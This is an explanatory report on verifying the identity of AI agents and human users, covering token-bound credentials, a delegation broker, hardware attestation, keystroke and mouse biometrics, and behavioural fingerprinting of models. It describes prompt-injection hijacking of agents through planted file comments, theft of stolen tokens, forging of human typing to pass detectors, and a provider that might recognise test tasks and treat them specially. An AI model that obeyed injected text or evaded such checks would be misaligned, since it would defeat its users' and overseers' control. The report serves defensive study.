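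Key-bound tokens might not have stopped these attackers altogether, because the attackers were inside the environment where Drift kept its tokens. Mandiant found that they also took secrets stored in environment variables, which are settings a program reads when it starts. If Drift had kept its signing keys in the same place, the attackers could have taken the keys along with the tokens. If the keys had been in a hardware module, the attackers would have had to send their requests through Drift's own systems while they still had access. That would have been slower and given defenders more chances to notice, but the requests might have come from approved addresses, so Okta's restriction might not have caught them.

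Some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys, which DPoP doesn't protect, and Clari/Salesloft had to ask them to revoke the keys themselves. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, stresses that many of the tokens were issued months earlier and still worked. Shorter lifetimes would have helped less than this suggests because, as The Hacker News reports, the attackers also took refresh tokens, which are used to replace expired access tokens.

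The only role of Drift's chat agent in this was to hold the tokens. Monitoring it for odd behaviour would have shown it chatting to website visitors as usual.

### Containing an agent that has been hijacked

Since a hijacked agent can pass a key check, one response is to limit what a hijacked agent can do. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) assumes that an attacker controls everything the model outputs, and requires that the agent still be unable to exceed the permissions delegated to it. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells security software for agents.

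Their design puts a broker between agents and tools. Suppose the coding agent asks a second agent to run the tests. The broker issues a new token that permits only that job, expires soon and works only for the second agent's workload identity. Only the workload a token is bound to can delegate it further, and each new token can narrow the permissions but never widen them. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the token's signature, whether anyone has revoked it, which workload is presenting it and whether it covers the requested action. The model plays no part in these decisions. Revoking a token also cancels those derived from it, and the broker logs the chain of delegation for each action.

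For comparison, Dantuluri and Sundi built a runtime modelled on common practice, in which agents share one broad bearer token and the model decides what is allowed. They tried four attacks on each system:

- manipulating an agent into misusing permissions it really has
- stealing and reusing a token
- using injected text to obtain extra permissions
- taking over a sub-agent

All four attacks succeeded against the ordinary runtime and failed against the broker. The broker also withstood 11 attacks aimed at its own design and accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. In 2,000 simulated cases with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could take all 8,100 with a shared bearer token and an average of 1.5 with the broker.

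These results are better evidence that the design works as intended than of how it would perform in use. No live model took part, and the broker is about 160 lines of code handling simplified actions. Any sound signature check should reject the 200,000 bad tokens. The gap between 1.5 and 8,100 depends on the sizes chosen for the tasks and the environment, as the paper acknowledges. The paper instead emphasises that the sub-agent's reach stays the same size as its task however large the environment grows, a useful property that doesn't depend on the particular numbers.

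The broker can block the first attack on the list, misuse of real permissions, only when the misuse exceeds what the narrowed token allows. A hijacked sub-agent whose job includes pushing code to the repository can still push the attacker's code.

In a further test, an attacker who could present both the stolen token and the victim's workload identity got through. The authors report this as "a stated assumption, not a flaw", which is fair, but it means the token's protection against theft is only as good as the process that issues workload identities.

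In practice that process is often missing. Dantuluri and Sundi examined LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three popular frameworks for building agents, and found that none confines an agent's permissions by default. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent and inspected the code of the other two. The authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, did somewhat better, partly because they tie each token to one server. But Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study of 7,973 live MCP servers, more than 40% of which offered tools without authentication. That study's researchers tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

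### What trusted hardware measures

SPIRE can check a machine through a private key in a security chip, which is good evidence of which machine it is but not of what it is running. Hardware attestation provides evidence of both. Many recent server processors can run a program, or a whole virtual machine, in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of memory that the machine's own operating system can't read. As the processor loads the code, it computes a hash of it, called the measurement. Changing even one character of the harness's code changes the measurement.

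When the code host or another verifier wants proof, it sends a random number. The processor signs that number together with the measurement, using a key whose certificate leads back to the manufacturer. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one for the approved version. The company can also have the harness's private key released only to a machine that passes this check. A key-bound token then depends on the right code running, so copying the harness to another machine isn't enough to use the token. Otsuka and colleagues argue that nobody can enforce an agent's uniqueness without tying it to hardware, because anyone with a model's files can run many copies of it.

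A verifier can request a new attestation as often as resources allow, but the new signature will usually cover an old measurement, the one the processor took when it loaded the code. The random number shows that the machine is answering now, not that anyone has examined the program's memory since the code was loaded.

Attestation relies on an earlier measurement of the software, which matters more for an agent than for most software because the text an agent reads also shapes what it does. If the processor measures a coding agent's harness at 9:00 and the agent opens a file with a planted comment at 9:40, an attestation at 9:45 will still match the approved version, even if the comment has changed what the agent does.

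The company could also measure the text. This would work for standing instructions and the list of local tools, which should stay the same during a task. Checking those at each renewal would catch some of the changes to memory and tools. It wouldn't work for the rest of the agent's context, because nobody can prepare approved hashes for files the agent hasn't opened yet.

The table applies the three kinds of proof to the six changes in the coding example.

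| Change | Workload identity | Key-bound token | Hardware attestation of the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen token | Helps if the service also demands the certificate | Stops a thief who lacks the key | Helps if only attested code can get the key |
| Provider substitutes the model | No | No | No |
| A file hijacks the agent | No | No | No |
| Memory or tools change | Only if the registered image changes | No | Only for files it measures |
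| Work moves to deployment | No | No | No |
| Behaviour drifts | No | No | No |

### Which model answered?

Model substitution is the only remaining gap that better proofs could close, because it changes who is acting. Otsuka and colleagues list a hash of the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, as one way to identify the model. It is harder to show that the model with that hash produced a particular answer. Without such evidence, a customer has to infer the model from its behaviour, which can only establish a probability.

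One proposal is for the provider to run the model inside trusted hardware and include the hash of its weights in the measurement. Nvidia's recent data-centre processors support attestation, so this is possible for large models. The harness would check the attestation before sending a prompt, and encrypt the prompt so that only the attested machine could read it. The provider would have to cooperate, and someone would have to publish the hash of the approved weights. Even then, the proof would cover the provider's hidden instructions to the model only if the provider included those in the measurement too.

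Confidence in the hardware has also fallen. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks (Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail) on trusted execution environments from Intel and AMD. WireTap and TEE.fail recovered the secret keys used to sign Intel's attestations, which would let an attacker forge a statement about what code is running. TEE.fail also showed that such forgeries could undermine Nvidia's protections for AI workloads. The equipment cost about $1,000 or less. All three attacks need physical access to the server, and the manufacturers say their products are not meant to resist this kind of attack.

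How much this matters depends on whom the customer distrusts. Attestation is about as good as it was before against a criminal who never has physical access to the server. But a customer who asks for proof of the model is worried about the provider, and the provider, or the data centre it rents from, does have that access. An established company might well decide that cheating in this way isn't worth the risk of exposure, but a customer who relies on that is judging the company's incentives, which attestation was supposed to make unnecessary.

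Cryptographic proofs avoid relying on the processor. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. A provider could publish a commitment to its model's weights, which fixes them without disclosing them, and then prove that a given answer came from running those weights on a given prompt. These proofs are slow to produce. In 2024 the zkLLM system needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and a coding agent may call its model hundreds of times in a task. An auditor with a copy of the weights could instead repeat a sample of requests and compare the answers. This takes less computation, but the provider has to share the weights and someone has to trust the auditor.

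The same mathematics can support the narrower claim that a particular request is allowed. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) defines a relation R(x, w) between a public statement x and private information w. The statement contains the agent's public identifier, hashes of the request and its context, the policy version, a one-time number and a timestamp. The private information contains the agent's secret key, the full request and context, and any confidential attributes the policy depends on.

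R(x, w) equals 1 only if four conditions all hold: the secret key matches the identifier, the request matches its hash, the context matches its hash, and the policy permits this request in this context. Without the key check, another agent could reuse the proof, and without the request check, a proof made for a harmless request could authorise a different one. In the coding example, the context could record whether the task was in testing or deployment, so a proof made for one phase would fail in the other.

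Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández built a working prototype of parts of this, but it leaves out the context condition, the one that would help with a change of phase. A hijacked agent could also produce a valid proof for any request the policy allows, since the harness holds the secret key. They single out a different problem as open, which is how to tie the authorised request to what the machine then does. For example, a proof might correctly show that the agent may run the test script, but someone could replace the script before the agent runs it.

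## How reliably does behaviour identify people?

A cryptographic key or a signed hardware measurement can be good evidence of which software is running, but neither can establish who is at the keyboard. Behavioural biometrics are meant to identify that person from habits, such as how they type and move the mouse. People do both anyway, so a system can check them throughout a session without interrupting. The evidence is statistical, and recent studies report equal error rates from under 1% to 37%. Much of that spread depends on what people typed and how long ago they enrolled.

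### From keystrokes to a decision

A keyboard registers when each key is pressed and released. *Transfer Learning of Keystroke Dynamics for Cross-Device User Authentication* (Kaluarachchi, Kandanaarachchi and colleagues, 2026) defines two basic measurements from these times. Hold time is the time between pressing a key and releasing it. Flight time is measured across two consecutive keys and, in its simplest form, is the time between releasing the first and pressing the second. This value is negative when the typist presses the second key before releasing the first, as fast typists often do.

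Suppose the developer in the coding example enrols by repeatedly typing a password that contains "the". For each measurement, the system stores the developer's average and how much it usually varies. When someone types the password later, the system divides each difference from the average by the usual variation and adds up the results. The division stops measurements that naturally vary a lot from dominating the total. *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (Parkinson, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested this method, called scaled Manhattan distance, alongside three others. The times below are invented, in milliseconds, with the scaled differences in brackets.

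| Measurement | Developer's average | Usual variation | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T held down | 95 | 10 | 105 (1.0) | 130 (3.5) |
| T released to H pressed | 60 | 20 | 90 (1.5) | 140 (4.0) |
| H held down | 80 | 10 | 85 (0.5) | 100 (2.0) |
| H released to E pressed | 40 | 20 | 70 (1.5) | 90 (2.5) |
| E held down | 90 | 10 | 95 (0.5) | 80 (1.0) |
| Total distance | | | 5.0 | 13.0 |

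If the threshold is 8, the system accepts the first sample and rejects the second. This score is a distance, so a lower threshold is stricter.

Newer systems replace this sum with a neural network that turns each sample into a list of numbers. Training moves lists from the same person closer together and lists from different people further apart. The developer's template, the stored record that new samples are compared with, is then the average of the lists from several enrolment sessions. The closer a new sample's list is to that average, the higher its similarity score.

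With a password, the system can compare the same keys in the same order each time. In free text, such as emails or code, the developer may not type the same phrase twice in an hour, so the system has to summarise the typing instead. Kaluarachchi and colleagues reduce 150 keystrokes at a time to 24 numbers, including the median hold time and the median flight times between keys a given distance apart on the keyboard.

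Continuous checking repeats this as evidence accumulates. *Active Authentication of Keyboard Users* (2018), an older study of 736 people, describes a system that assessed the latest 550 keystrokes and made a new decision after every 55 more. The first decision took about 200 seconds of typing, and later ones came roughly every 20 seconds. The system caught 92% of impostors within seven decisions, or 385 keystrokes, which took over two minutes to type. Some of this delay is unavoidable because most of the 550 keystrokes still belong to the real user when an impostor takes over. A shorter window would respond sooner but give noisier scores. A command that deletes a directory can be shorter than 55 characters, so an intruder could finish typing it before the system made a new decision.

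### What the error rates leave out

*KVC-onGoing* (Stragapede, Vera-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest public comparison, the Keystroke Verification Challenge. Its data come from more than 185,000 people who each memorised and typed 15 short English sentences, and the organisers held some of them out for testing. *Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication* (Dibya, Minar and colleagues, 2026) uses two smaller datasets. In one, 133 people typed the password "greyc laboratory" over 110 days in 2009, and in the other, 75 people typed free text. Parkinson and colleagues had 85 people type 40 different passwords, four times each, in weekly sessions for eight weeks. Kaluarachchi and colleagues tested whether a system could still recognise 114 people after they moved from a phone to a tablet.

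| Study | What people typed | People tested | Conditions | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stragapede and colleagues | Short sentences | 15,000 | Desktop, one sitting | 3.33% (best system) |
| Stragapede and colleagues | Short sentences | 5,000 | Phone, one sitting | 3.61% (best system) |
| Dibya and colleagues | One password | 133 | Weeks or months after enrolment | 3.77% |
| Dibya and colleagues | Free text | 75 | Four neural networks combined | 10.05% |
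| Kaluarachchi and colleagues | Fixed and free text | 114 | Phone to tablet | 14.2% |
| Parkinson and colleagues | 40 passwords | 85 | Same week as enrolment | 14.6–27.2% |
| Parkinson and colleagues | 40 passwords | 85 | Seven weeks after enrolment | 25.5–37.1% |

At an equal error rate of 3.33%, the system accepts one impostor in thirty and refuses genuine users equally often. *Multimodal User Authentication via Keystroke-Triggered Fusion of Glove-Based Finger Pressure* (2026), a study of sensor gloves for typists, also reports results at 0.1% false acceptance, because that is "what a deployment would be tuned to". At that setting, the challenge's best system wrongly refused 44% of samples from desktop users and 64% from phone users. Each sample was a single sentence, typically about 48 keystrokes, so a system that combined several samples would probably do better.

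The challenge's organisers also report an equal error rate of only 0.77% on desktop when each person has their own threshold. But they chose each threshold using the same scores they then graded, which isn't possible in a working system, because its operators don't know in advance which samples will come from impostors.

Dibya and colleagues report a far lower error rate for fixed passwords than Parkinson and colleagues, although both tested people weeks after they enrolled. The test designs explain some of the gap. Dibya and colleagues trained their system on the people it would later recognise, using the first quarter of each person's sessions (about 14 on average), all with one 16-character password. Parkinson and colleagues tested people the system had never seen in training, with up to five enrolment sessions and passwords of roughly 6 to 12 characters. They trained their two neural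 networks on only about 51 people at a time and think that more data and computing power would improve the results. They can't say which differences matter most.

Another part of the gap may come from when people typed rather than how. The day of the week was the most important of the 231 features in Dibya and colleagues' password system, and the hour of the day was sixth. They suggest that people type differently on a tired Monday than on a Friday, but a simpler explanation is that each volunteer tended to come in on particular days, so the system partly learned their timetables. An impostor could match the day-of-the-week feature by choosing the right day.

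High accuracy on passwords is weak evidence that continuous checking will work. People type a familiar password from muscle memory, with little variation, but they stop to think when they write. When Dibya and colleagues applied their password model to free text, its accuracy fell from 96% to 33%. A system built for free text did much better, but it still rejected about one in six genuine samples at a 5% false acceptance rate. On a third dataset, they found that accuracy was 95% when the training data included part of the later session and 86% when it didn't. A continuous system always has to check a session that wasn't in its training data, and because it checks repeatedly, even a low false rejection rate can cause many interruptions.

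Dibya and colleagues calculate that an impostor would have only a 0.38% chance of passing both the password check and the free-text check. They multiply the two error rates, 3.77% and 10.05%, which assumes that the errors are independent and that the impostor has to pass both checks. But someone who sits down at an unlocked laptop faces the password check only if the free-text check raises an alarm. At the same error rates, an impostor who knows the password has a 10.05% chance of going unnoticed at the first free-text decision, plus about a 3.4% chance of raising an alarm and then passing the password check, for a total of about 13%. Later free-text decisions would reduce that total by an amount that depends on whether the system's errors tend to repeat.

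The template also gets out of date. Parkinson and colleagues found that all four methods became less accurate over the eight weeks, with each week adding 1.7 percentage points to the chance of a wrong decision. The method that was most accurate at the start remained so, but its equal error rate rose from 14.6% to 25.5%. The researchers recommend that people re-enrol on a schedule.

Other evidence suggests slower ageing. Dibya and colleagues found that two-thirds of their password typists changed speed significantly over 110 days, yet the error rate of a simple distance method stayed close to 18.5% for 90 days. People may settle into a stable rhythm when they practise one password but not when they rotate through 40, though neither study tested this.

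### Mouse movement

Mouse dynamics identify people in much the same way, using the cursor's path and speed. *Temporal Image Representations for Mouse Dynamics Authentication* (Li, Devlen and Hou, 2026) divides the record into groups of 125 cursor positions and turns each group into an image. In the paper's best method, each pixel encodes the distance between two positions, along with information about speed or direction. A neural network already trained on ordinary pictures then learns to tell users apart. A single image was too unreliable to use alone, so the system combines the scores of several before it decides.

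Li and colleagues report average equal error rates for mouse dynamics from 0.59% to 12.70% across four public datasets. Two test sets from one of these datasets gave 5.21% and 12.70%, so a single figure for the method would mean little. Accuracy generally improved when the image included the cursor's position on the screen. Where people move the cursor is a real habit, but it may partly reflect how they arrange their windows, and an intruder at the same desk would find those windows already in place.

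### Faking a person's typing

Most published error rates come from zero-effort attacks, in which researchers submit one person's ordinary typing under somebody else's name, with no attempt at imitation. Dibya and colleagues tested only this kind of attack, and they list not testing deliberate imitation as a limitation of their study.

*GANTouch* (2022) describes an attack called snoop-forge-replay, in which the attacker obtains samples of the victim's typing, uses them to generate as many new samples as needed, and feeds these to the checking system for the rest of the session. The attacker also needs a way to insert false keystrokes, such as a malicious browser extension.

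*On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* (Condrey, 2026) lists success rates from earlier attacks on identity checks. Tey and colleagues had people practise a victim's typing rhythm, and these imitations succeeded 20–40% of the time. An attack that used typing statistics from the general population and no samples from the victim succeeded about half the time. Two attacks with synthetic typing succeeded about 60% of the time or more. These studies attacked different systems, so the figures can't be used to rank the methods, but all are far above the few per cent that zero-effort tests suggest.

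Condrey, who works for the company Writerslogic, also attacked detectors that use typing rhythm to judge whether a person or a program entered an essay. Five detectors, trained on 13,000 sessions of human typing and on simple automation, separated the two perfectly. Condrey then gave them 2,000 forged sessions, and at least 99.8% passed as human. The simplest forgery drew each delay at random from a pool of real human delays. Stricter settings caught more forgeries but also refused many real users. One threshold on how much the delays varied refused 33% of human typists and still let through 44% of the forgeries made by a neural network.

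These detectors had seen no forgeries in training. Lotto, Marchiori and Conti (2026) show how much such training helps in *QUACK! Making the (Rubber) Ducky Talk*. They study liveness detection, which tests whether a living person produced the input. It is meant to defend against devices such as the USB Rubber Ducky, which registers as a keyboard when plugged in and then types commands. Criminals have mailed similar devices to company employees. The detector uses only hold and flight times, and it needs no enrolment because it doesn't try to identify the typist.

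Lotto and colleagues made synthetic versions of 18,816 human typing sessions, keeping the text and replacing the timing, and tested whether a detector could recognise them. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random machine sample as more machine-like than a random human one, so guessing would score 0.5. After training on a mixture of forgeries, and using 70 keystrokes at a time, the detector scored above 0.9 against nine of twelve methods of generating false timing, 0.89 against another, and only about 0.71 against the last two. Those two methods were simple. One copied pairs of hold and flight times from human data, and the other chose each timing according to the one before. Forgeries from neural networks were easier to detect.

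Detectors trained on one kind of forgery often failed on another, so an attacker may gain more from a method the detector hasn't seen than from a sophisticated one. Lotto and colleagues used only recorded and simulated data, and have not yet tested physical devices or measured how often the detector would raise false alarms during ordinary work. Liveness detection is also easier to fool than an identity check, since any human-looking rhythm will pass.

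In another of Condrey's attacks, which involves no forgery, people copied out essays written by a language model. The variation in their typing put all 34 sessions above the detector's threshold for human input. The detector was right that a person was typing, but while typing rhythm is evidence of who pressed the keys, it reveals very little about who decided what to type.

### What changes when the subject is software

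Despite these weaknesses, typing rhythm carries information about identity because each person has one body, their habits usually change slowly, and other people find those habits hard to copy. *LABBA* (Halim, Chekole and Zhou, 2026), a paper on recognising phone users by how they blow on the microphone, describes biometric traits as "difficult to replicate or share", but notes that behaviour varies with mood, fatigue and surroundings. Agents also have measurable habits, and the next section covers how well these identify them, but the three assumptions about people hold much less well for software.

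A person can't type in two cities at once, so apparent simultaneous typing is evidence of an impostor. For agents this can be normal, because many copies of one configuration can run at once. Their behaviour might reveal which configuration is running but not which copy the user authorised. If a copy behaves exactly like the original, its scores follow the same distribution, so a system that accepts the original 95% of the time will also accept the copy 95% of the time. The equal error rate is therefore 50%, and observing the agent for longer doesn't lower it.

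If behaviour is assumed to change slowly, a system can update a person's template a little at a time. This is risky even with people, because an impostor can shift gradually towards the victim's behaviour while the template follows, an attack called frog-boiling. Dibya and colleagues try to prevent it by penalising updates that move too far from the original template. That is reasonable for people, whose typing seldom changes completely overnight, but an agent's behaviour can change that much whenever its provider updates the model. A system with such a limit would refuse the legitimate new version, and removing the limit might let it accept any replacement. The developer could enrol the new version from scratch, but would first need some other reason to trust it, such as a signed notice from the provider. Between updates, an agent may behave more consistently than a person, because a fixed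 model doesn't get tired or gradually learn to type faster.

People and agents differ most in how hard their behaviour is to copy. To imitate a person, an attacker needs samples and either practice or a program that generates similar timing, and the results are imperfect. Someone with an agent's files can copy it just by running them. An outsider may lack the agent's private instructions and memory but can often rent the same model from the same provider. Behaviour can't act as a secret if many people can legitimately buy it, but a cryptographic key can, because each copy of an agent can have its own.

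### When an agent uses its user's browser

Suppose the developer is logged in to the code host and asks an agent to fill in a release form in the same browser. The code host monitors typing to detect intruders. The developer has approved the agent's work, but whether the monitoring system reports an intruder will depend largely on how the agent enters text.

Some agents insert text directly into the form, which leaves no keystrokes to score, and they may click without moving the cursor across the screen. The system must then either rely on its last score, which came from the developer's behaviour, or treat the missing data as suspicious.

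Other agents send individual keystrokes. Condrey simulated common browser automation tools with random delays of 30 to 80 milliseconds, and the detectors distinguished the simulated typing from human typing without error. An identity check would probably report that the developer isn't typing, and a liveness detector would report a machine. Both would be correct, but they would give the same results if the keystrokes came from a malicious USB device. They would also raise an alarm every time the developer used the agent, and the developer would soon learn to ignore it.

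The agent's maker could add human-like delays to avoid the alarm, but the authorised agent would then resemble a forger, and a detector trained to catch forgers would also catch it. The developer and the agent may also take turns typing, so that a window of 550 keystrokes contains input from both. Lotto and colleagues list mixed human and machine input among the conditions that still need testing.

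Enrolling the agent as a second permitted typist wouldn't help much. The delays between its keystrokes come mainly from the automation tool, so any other agent using the same tool would look similar. The delays would also stay the same if a web page hijacked the agent and changed what it typed into the form.

A more sensible arrangement is to pause the typing check while the agent works and resume it when the developer returns. The code host would then need reliable notice of each handover, because otherwise an intruder could claim to be the agent. A token that names both the user and the agent could provide this notice if the agent has its own credentials and doesn't use the developer's open session.

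Typing behaviour could still be useful when the code host requires fresh approval before a release, because a liveness check might detect an agent entering the developer's password. But a password provides perhaps 16 keystrokes, which is near the bottom of the range from 10 to 70 where QUACK's accuracy rose rapidly. Requiring the developer to touch a security key would give stronger evidence that a person was there.

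## Can an AI agent be recognised by how it acts?

Software can measure an AI agent's habits much as it measures a person's typing. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses differences in these habits to check which model a coding agent is running on. In one example, three models received the same small bug to fix. DeepSeek V4-Pro read the file, edited it and replied. Kimi K2.7 read the file again after changing it. MiniMax M3 looked at related code and ran the unit tests.

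A recogniser might learn to identify the product (such as ChatGPT's browsing agent), the model behind it, the exact version of that model, or the individual instance, meaning the one copy that holds this developer's instructions, notes and token. A match proves identity only at that level. The developer in the coding example authorised an instance, so a recogniser that identifies only the product would also accept every other customer's copy. Recognising the model is enough to detect model substitution, though, and behaviour might supply evidence that the agent's credentials can't.

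The evidence also depends on who is watching. The company that runs the harness can record every command, file edit and test result. A website's operator sees only requests, clicks, scrolling and keystrokes. Someone monitoring the network between the agent and the website sees little more than the size and timing of encrypted messages.

### Six small tasks for a coding agent

Wang and colleagues' method, LIDAR, suits a company like the one in the coding example, which can keep its harness unchanged during a test but can't inspect the provider's model. LIDAR gives the agent three small programming tasks, each in two versions that differ in one respect.

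| Task | Ordinary version | Changed version | What the records show |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERIFY: fix a function that mishandles text made only of spaces | The agent decides whether to test its fix | The instructions require a test run and a report | Whether and how the agent checks its own work |
| RECOVER: run the tests, fix a function that recognises even numbers, confirm that the tests pass | The tests run normally | The first test run fails with a temporary error that is safe to retry | Whether the agent retries at once, looks for the cause or changes something |
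| RESOLVE: make a function trim usernames and put them in lower case, without editing the tests | The tests agree with the instructions | One test demands that capital letters stay | Whether the agent follows the instructions and leaves the test alone |

Each version runs in a fresh session on a clean copy of the files, with no memory of the others. The six records together make one sample, which produces one verdict.

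LIDAR turns the sample into 272 numbers. Of these, 144 describe particular runs, for example whether the agent tested its work after the last edit, or reported a successful test without having run one. The other 128 are averages and standard deviations (a measure of spread) across the six runs, for behaviour such as how often the agent reads, edits and tests, and in what order. LIDAR leaves out response times and the names of the model and provider. It keeps the results from both versions of a task, not only the difference between them, because an agent that always tests and one that never does would both show a difference of zero.

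### How LIDAR scores a sample

Enrolment consists of running the six tasks 15 times for each model in each harness. LIDAR then puts all the features on a common scale by subtracting each feature's average and dividing by its standard deviation. The scaled values resemble the scaled differences in the typing example, but adding them up would work badly here because many of the features overlap. An agent that runs more tests will usually run more tests after its last edit, so a simple sum would count one habit twice.

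LIDAR therefore uses a distance that takes account of how the features vary together:

d² = (x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m)

Here x is the list of 272 numbers for the new sample and m is a reference point for one model. The covariance matrix, Σ, describes how much each feature varies when the same model repeats the tasks, and how each pair of features varies together. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives less weight to differences that the same model often produces by chance.

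In a made-up example, the two features are how many tests a model runs overall and how many it runs after its last edit. Both have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. One sample is 1 above the reference on both features. Another is 1 above on tests overall and 1 below on tests after the last edit. The ordinary squared distance is 2 for both samples, but LIDAR's is about 1.1 for the first and 10 for the second, because the same model would rarely run many tests overall and few after its last edit.

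Each model has 15 reference points, one for each enrolment sample. LIDAR moves each point three-quarters of the way towards the model's average, which reduces the influence of odd runs without discarding them. The score for a model is then

s = log[(1/n) Σᵢ exp(−dᵢ²/2t)]

where n is the number of reference points, dᵢ² is the squared distance to reference point i, and Σᵢ means adding up over all of them. The setting t, which controls how quickly a match loses value with distance, is 4. The exponential is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the distance grows.

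Suppose model P has two reference points at squared distances of 4 and 20 from the new sample, and model Q has two at 12. The exponentials are 0.61 and 0.08 for P, and 0.22 twice for Q. Their averages are 0.34 and 0.22, which give scores of −1.07 and −1.50. The average squared distance is 12 for both models, but LIDAR would choose P because one close match raises the score more than two mediocre ones.

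Wang and colleagues tested LIDAR on 24 models from eight families. It identified the right model for 91.4% of samples in the OpenCode harness, 98.9% in OpenHands and 96.3% in mini-swe-agent. Guessing would be right about 4% of the time. The mini-swe-agent result is the most convincing because they had already chosen the features and scoring using the other two harnesses. The best of three earlier methods, which compares the distribution of a model's answers, was right for between 67% and 81% of samples.

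The 24 models include close relatives such as GLM-5.1, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, so LIDAR can often tell versions apart when it has references for each. It combines evidence from many behavioural features. In a typical correct identification, the most informative group of related features supplied only 10–12% of the evidence.

References are only as trustworthy as the service that produced them, and for a model whose weights are secret, the provider may be the only source. If the provider was already serving a cheaper model during enrolment, LIDAR would store that model's behaviour under the advertised name and continue to accept it as a match. LIDAR is therefore better suited to showing that a service has changed than to showing that it was originally labelled correctly.

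### Models that nobody enrolled

Those accuracy figures apply only when the model behind the service is one of the 24 with references. Wang and colleagues also ran an open-set test, which includes models without references. They used references for 16 models, trained a detector for unfamiliar behaviour on four others, and kept the last four for the final test, one each from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and GLM families. The 16 included other members of those families, so the test reasonably approximates a provider replacing a model with another from the same family.

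| Harness | Right model named, all 24 enrolled | Genuine model correctly accepted, 16 enrolled | Unknown model wrongly accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 91.4% | 75.8% | 15.0% | 80.4% |
| OpenHands | 98.9% | 70.8% | 11.7% | 79.6% |
| mini-swe-agent | 96.3% | 73.0% | 12.3% | 80.3% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of genuine samples correctly accepted and the share of unknown samples refused. For OpenCode, these shares are 75.8% and 85.0%. OpenHands has the best result when every model is enrolled but the worst rate of correct acceptance when some aren't, so accuracy on known models is a poor guide to this harder task. There are also only four unknown models, so one unusual model could change the rate of wrong acceptance considerably.

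The threshold matters here, as it did for typing. When more of the calibration data was used to train the detector and less to set its threshold, the wrong acceptance rate fell to 2.5%, but the correct acceptance rate also fell, to 58.8%. With this split, a company would reject or misidentify the genuine model in about two in five checks.

For a company checking a provider's claim, the rate of wrong acceptance somewhat overstates the risk of missing a substitute. A substitute passes only if LIDAR accepts it and matches it to the advertised model. A match to any other enrolled model would still contradict the claim. False alarms are a bigger problem. If a provider substituted an unenrolled model in 1% of checks, 1,000 checks with OpenCode would produce about 240 alarms about the genuine model and at most ten about a substitute. Repeating a failed check would help if the failures are random,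 but much less if a few models account for most of them.

### Watching a session without testing it

LIDAR takes its samples from separate test sessions, so it identifies the model that the service supplies for the test tasks. The service may be using a different model to work on the developer's failing test. A dishonest provider might even recognise the test tasks and treat them specially, which the next section discusses. Observing the working session avoids this problem, but limits the evidence to whatever behaviour the agent's ordinary task produces.

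In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) studied whether a website could work out which AI model was visiting it. They were concerned that a hostile site could then choose an attack that works on that model. They had 14 models answer questions using Wikipedia and look for products on Amazon, with 1,050 tasks in all. A script in each page recorded clicks, scrolling, keystrokes and page changes to the millisecond. The researchers reduced each session to 41 features, such as how much the agent's pauses varied, where on the screen it clicked and how far down it scrolled.

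They report F1, which is high for a model only if the classifier finds most of that model's sessions and most of the sessions it gives that label really belong to the model. With the most accurate of the five kinds of classifier they tried, the highest single result was 0.97, for Qwen3.5-27B on one set of Wikipedia questions. (The paper's abstract gives the maximum as 0.96.) The average over all 14 models (macro F1) was between 0.73 and 0.79 on the four sets of tasks, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. The lowest single result was 0.45. With only two models to choose between, macro F1 rose to about 0.97.

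Timing was the most informative kind of evidence, but it can change for reasons unrelated to the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested part of this problem by running three models on two different serving programs. A classifier trained on sessions from one program scored 0.83–0.84 on sessions from the other, compared with 0.94–0.97 when it had trained on both. Without timing, the scores were around 0.70–0.74. The researchers did not vary the processors or the location of the servers, so it is unclear how well the method would work if a provider moved its model to another data centre.

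Unknown models were a greater problem. The researchers left out one model at a time, trained on the other 13, and measured the chance that the detector would rate a session by the missing model as less familiar than a session by a known one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the results ranged from 0.38 to 0.84. Seed-2.0-Lite was on average the easiest model to name when the classifier had samples of it. Without them, it scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks, which means the detector tended to rate its sessions as more familiar than those of known models.

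### When the harness or the task changes

In most of these tests, the classifier trained on the same kind of sessions it later had to recognise. Lugoloobi and colleagues also changed the task, the website and the harness, one at a time.

| What the classifier trained on | Models | Macro F1 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same set of tasks | 14 | 0.73–0.79 | about 0.07 |
| Another set of tasks on the same site | 14 | 0.41–0.56 | about 0.07 |
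| Both sets of tasks on that site | 14 | 0.71–0.81 | about 0.07 |
| Tasks on the other site | 14 | 0.26–0.30 | about 0.07 |
| The same harness | 6 | 0.80–0.83 | about 0.17 |
| The other harness | 6 | 0.10–0.21 | about 0.17 |
| Both harnesses | 6 | 0.74–0.81 | about 0.17 |

The classifier lost nearly all of its ability to recognise models when they ran in a new harness. One of the two harnesses shows the model only screenshots, while the other also supplies the text of the page's code, so the same model has different information and different ways to act. The classifier had learned how a model behaves in a particular harness. Training it on both harnesses fixed the problem only for those two.

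New instructions had a similar effect. In a test with four models, the researchers replaced a general request to find a product with a step-by-step browsing procedure. A classifier trained on the original wording fell from a macro F1 of 0.92 to 0.44, then rose to 0.96 after retraining on sessions with the new wording. The researchers intended the procedure as a possible defence against recognition, but a developer might make a similar change during routine work and trigger a false alarm about model substitution.

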